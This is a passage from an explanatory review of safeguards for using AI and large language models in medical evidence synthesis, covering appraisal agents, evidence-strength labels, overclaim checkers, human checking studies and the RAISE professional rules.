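Removing the reliability analysis lowered Llama's score by 4.0 points, less than removing the heterogeneity analysis (5.3) or the applicability analysis (9.3). With 300 questions, a 4-point drop could easily be chance. Exam questions also have one right answer, so they can't test whether the system's output makes clear to readers how strong the evidence is.

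### Appraisal as a separate step

DeepER-Med, a research agent developed mainly at the US National Library of Medicine, appraises evidence before it writes (Wang, Wei and colleagues, *DeepER-Med*, 2026). It splits a question into simpler ones and searches sources such as PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov for each. It then screens the results for methodological quality, relevance and strength, and users can set preferences for what to include. References come straight from the databases, which prevents an LLM from inventing them.

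Eleven experts wrote 100 research questions and rated the answers from DeepER-Med and three rivals (OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google AI Mode) without knowing which system had produced them. They judged 77 of DeepER-Med's answers highly accurate, compared with 69 for the best rival. They rated its references highly relevant for 81 questions, compared with 59 for the best rival. The experts also co-wrote the paper, though hiding the systems' names should have limited any bias. In a separate test on eight cancer cases, DeepER-Med's conclusions agreed with a hospital panel's recommendations in seven.

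These are good results for the whole system, but they don't show that the appraisal step helped. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that splits up the question, accuracy on one dataset fell from 79.2% to 74.4%, but they report no similar test without appraisal. More than half of the experts' questions were about basic biology, such as what controls a particular immune cell, rather than whether a treatment works. Highly cited older studies still sometimes overshadowed newer findings.

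### Visible strength labels

Ranking studies by strength doesn't tell a reader how strong each one is. Policy Atlas's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes an attempt to give policymakers that information. The developers first had an LLM give each document up to five stars using a rubric. The ratings were inconsistent, and users couldn't tell how the tool had reached them.

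The LLM now only chooses a category for each paper, such as systematic review or expert opinion, based on the title and abstract. Ordinary code then assigns that category's fixed base score and applies simple rules, such as a penalty for small samples in studies of cause and effect. Users see the category and the LLM's reason for choosing it. For a group of similar policies, the code takes the highest qualifying score and caps it if, for example, there is only one study.

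This is an improvement, because a user who disagrees with a score can see whether the problem is the category or the rule. The developers compared several models and prompts on 90 human-labelled documents and chose GPT-5.2 because it was the most accurate, but they don't say how accurate it was.

Even a correct category can give a false sense of precision. The base score depends on study design, so the flawed RECORD trial of rosiglitazone would start with the same score as a well-run trial, and the abstract would seldom reveal the difference. When studies of a group of policies disagree, none of the caps that Policy Atlas mentions limits the group's score. One strong study that found no effect and several weak ones that found a benefit could therefore produce a high score, which a reader might take as strong evidence that the policy works.

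The developers kept the scale coarse to make it easier to understand. Randomised trials get the same base score as quasi-experimental studies, which estimate effects without random assignment. A coarse scale seems sensible, since an abstract does not provide enough information to justify finer scores.

Labelling tools, like citation checkers, raise many false alarms when what they look for is rare. If 20 of 100 claims have strong support and a tool labels 80% of both strong and weak claims correctly, half of its "strong" labels are wrong. The same problem applies to tools that use a model's activations to flag weak claims. Where human reviewers have already published a GRADE rating, copying it is safer than generating a new one.

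### Checking the draft for overclaims

Another approach is to search the finished text for claims that go too far. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a system built on Claude that takes a review from search to manuscript, and then scans the manuscript for 12 kinds of overclaim:

| Overclaim | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal language for non-randomised data | "Smoking caused increased mortality", in a cohort study |
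| Going beyond the population studied | "All patients with cancer should", from a study of one type of breast cancer |
| A recommendation with no level of evidence | "Clinicians should prescribe" |
| An unsupported superlative | "The most effective treatment" |
| Certain language for an uncertain finding | "This clearly demonstrates", with a wide confidence interval |
| Conclusions about outcomes nobody measured | Claims about safety from data on benefit alone |
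| Ignoring disagreement between studies | "Treatment consistently improves", when I² is 72% |
| Confusing statistical significance with importance | "Highly significant (p<0.001)", to imply a large effect |
| Treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect | "No difference in mortality was found", from two trials with 200 people |
| Playing down harms | A long discussion of benefits and one sentence on safety |
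| Long-term claims from short studies | "Long-term survival benefit", from 12 months of data |
| Claiming superiority over an untested treatment | "Superior to standard chemotherapy", without a direct comparison |

(I² estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance.)

The list covers many of the errors that LLMs make, including GPT-4.1's mistake about fluids during surgery. But Lin and Yeh haven't measured how many overclaims the scan finds or how often it raises a false alarm. They say they have no validation data for any part of meta-pipe and are now testing whether it can reproduce published Cochrane reviews.

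The scan protects against overstatement, but none of its 12 patterns catches a claim that is too weak. A text that hedged everything could therefore pass, and the scan may encourage such hedging. For example, a single cohort study can't prove that smoking kills, but the evidence as a whole is overwhelming. If a writer softened the claim every time it rested on observational data, one of the best-supported findings in medicine would sound tentative.

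*ScientistCrew* (2026) reports tests of similar checkers outside medicine. In one checker, an LLM first lists what a paper did not test, then examines every sentence that mentions one of those things or uses a universal word such as "all". It caught four of the five overreaching sentences that people had found in five papers, while an earlier version caught three. A simpler check in ordinary code caught two, but also flagged five sentences that people had accepted in the same paper. The developers wrote the rules after seeing the people's answers, so the checker may do worse on new papers.

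*RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a different method, which finds the passages, figures and tables relevant to a claim and scores how far the claim goes beyond that evidence. Models trained for this task scored overstatement more accurately than models without the training. This kind of check depends on what the paper reports, so it can't show whether the study was biased.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions of information. The test didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every sentence would have done well. But the missed deletions are still worrying for evidence synthesis, where leaving out a large trial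 can do more harm than wording a sentence badly.

### Do people catch the errors?

Nearly every set of rules for AI in evidence synthesis requires a person to check the output. This works well for data extraction, where the right answer is usually printed in the article. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction by Claude, checked by a person, with extraction done entirely by people during six real reviews. Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, accuracy was 91.0% with AI and 89.0% without. Major errors affected 2.5% and 2.7% of items, respectively, and using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

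Smaller studies also found that AI saved time, though checking takes up much of the time. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reported that the AI needed 26.6 seconds per study. Extraction and human review together took just under 14 minutes, which was still 22 minutes faster than extraction by people. In a randomised crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, average times were 27.5 minutes with an LLM and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

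An older tool saved much less time. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, a person took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract data from a trial, and 13.8 minutes to check and correct the tool's version. Having a second person check the first person's work took another 8.0 minutes. Correcting a poor draft can take almost as long as starting from scratch.

These studies don't show how often people accept an AI system's mistakes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of carbon emissions in company reports. Some only had to flag wrong values, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections were more likely to accept wrong values, apparently because accepting them was less work.

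People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or other demographic traits did. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. Bonus payments for good performance made no consistent difference.

The participants were not trained reviewers, who may be more careful because their names go on the finished review. But trained reviewers will probably also miss some wrong risk-of-bias ratings if they can accept a rating with one click but must write a paragraph to change it. Review software should make accepting a rating take as much work as rejecting it, for example by requiring a supporting quotation either way.

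Reviewers sometimes overrule AI. The people who checked ROBOTO2's ratings more than halved the number of trials rated high-risk, though this doesn't show that their corrections were right. Having two people check doesn't fully solve the problem. Beck and colleagues point out that when several people see the same AI suggestion, their agreement can make the result look more accurate than it is.

Having the person screen before the AI avoids this influence. Rapid reviews often use only one screener, who misses an estimated 13% of relevant studies. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Cochrane Rapid Reviews Methods Group, suggests having AI re-examine the records that the person rejected. If the AI missed 28% of relevant studies, the median in the tests that Clark and colleagues reviewed,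 and its mistakes were independent of the person's, the two together would miss 0.13 × 0.28 = 3.6%. The real figure would probably be higher because some records are hard for both.

Teams that use AI to save time can't recheck everything. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* therefore recommends targeted checks on the guideline system Quicker, which extracted numbers with only about 72% precision. People would check a sample of borderline studies, the main results of important trials, and risk-of-bias ratings where data are missing. Starting with the studies that carry the most weight would also make sense.

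### Professional rules

The main rules come from RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), an initiative by more than 30 specialists from organisations around the world. It began because people kept asking specialists which AI tools to use and there was too little evidence to answer, according to slides on the website of ICASR, a group that works on automating reviews. The team published a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in 2025. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from the software company Nested Knowledge, dates the current framework to April 2026.

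Thomas and Hair explained the guidance to a US National Academies committee that month in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Under it, reviewers ask what a tool is for, where its training and test data came from, and whether it performs well enough before they use it. They then decide whether to use it, use it with extra precautions, or not use it. If AI screens studies, extracts data or appraises quality, reviewers should test it within their own review. A person should check any text it drafts.

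Thomas and Hair also warn that "summarisation is not synthesis", which is the right distinction for readers who mistake a fluent answer for a review. But they acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on how well a tool must perform. Two teams could therefore follow the same rules and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

In October 2025 four organisations that publish reviews endorsed RAISE's aims: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health research) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. Authors remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI.

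The most useful rule for preserving differences between strong and weak findings requires authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgment. It explicitly covers risk of bias, certainty ratings and text about the overall strength of the evidence. Authors should name the tool and version, explain why it is suitable, and describe its limitations and any interest they have in it. They don't usually need to declare help with spelling or grammar. Cochrane's rapid reviews group goes further and tells authors not to automate any step fully.

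Guideline bodies such as NICE have similar policies, but none of these documents reports how many teams comply. There is some reason for concern about compliance, because Lai and colleagues found that even researchers testing LLMs for systematic reviews reported few details of the models, though many of those studies predate the rules. Compliance will also be hard to check, since a team that discloses no AI use may have used none or may have hidden it.

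Lin and Yeh require people to make five decisions in meta-pipe, but they describe this as a way to build trust, not a proven way to improve quality. A person could make the system's output worse by overruling a correct judgment. Until we know how often this happens, it is still sensible to require human decisions, because someone has to be accountable for a review that affects patients.

### One sentence before and after

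Suppose the three small trials and one large trial measured whether a drug prevents relapses. A system finds all four, but the small trials match the question's wording best and the LLM reads only the top three. The table shows how the sentence might change if each safeguard worked as intended:

| Safeguards | Summary |
|---|---|
| None | The drug reduces relapses by 39%, so doctors should prescribe it. |
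| Overclaim check | The drug may reduce relapses by 39%. |
| Ranking by strength added | Two small trials found that the drug reduced relapses by 39%, but a large trial found no effect. |
| Strength labels added | Two small trials at high risk of bias found that the drug reduced relapses by 39%, but a large trial at low risk of bias found no effect. |
| Human reviewer added | The drug results in little to no difference in relapses (risk ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.91 to 1.10; high certainty). |

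The overclaim check makes the sentence more cautious, but the sentence is still wrong because the LLM hasn't read the large trial. Changing the ranking brings the biggest improvement, but a reader still has to work out which trials to believe until the reviewer applies GRADE and excludes the small trials for their high risk of bias.

### Steps left unprotected

The safeguards protect different steps, and the evidence for them varies:

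| Safeguard | Step it protects | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| META-RAG | Choosing among studies already found | Small gains on exam questions |
| DeepER-Med | Choosing and appraising studies | Good expert ratings, but no test of appraisal alone |
| Policy Atlas | Showing strength to the reader | Test on 90 documents, accuracy not given |
| meta-pipe's overclaim scan | Wording | No measurement of accuracy |
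| Human checking | Any step, but mainly tested on data extraction | As accurate as people alone, and usually faster |
| RAISE and the joint statement | Disclosure and responsibility in formal reviews | No figures on compliance |

Searching is the least protected step. META-RAG can reorder the 15 articles it retrieves, but if the decisive trial ranks sixteenth, none of its three analyses will include it. A person who checks the final text is also unlikely to notice a missing study. Comparing the retrieved articles with a published review or a trial registry would help, but only if a review already exists or the trial was registered.

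An LLM that goes straight from abstracts to a conclusion also skips the step of combining the studies' results. meta-pipe avoids this by pooling results with standard statistical software and copying the numbers into the manuscript.

The professional rules also don't cover what happens after a review is published. Even if a Cochrane team discloses every use of AI and words each finding carefully, a chatbot may drop the certainty rating when it answers a patient's question. Soares-Weiser asks how Cochrane can protect the integrity of its reviews outside its own website. RAISE includes recommendations for developers of review tools, but a company that runs a general chatbot has no obligation to follow them.
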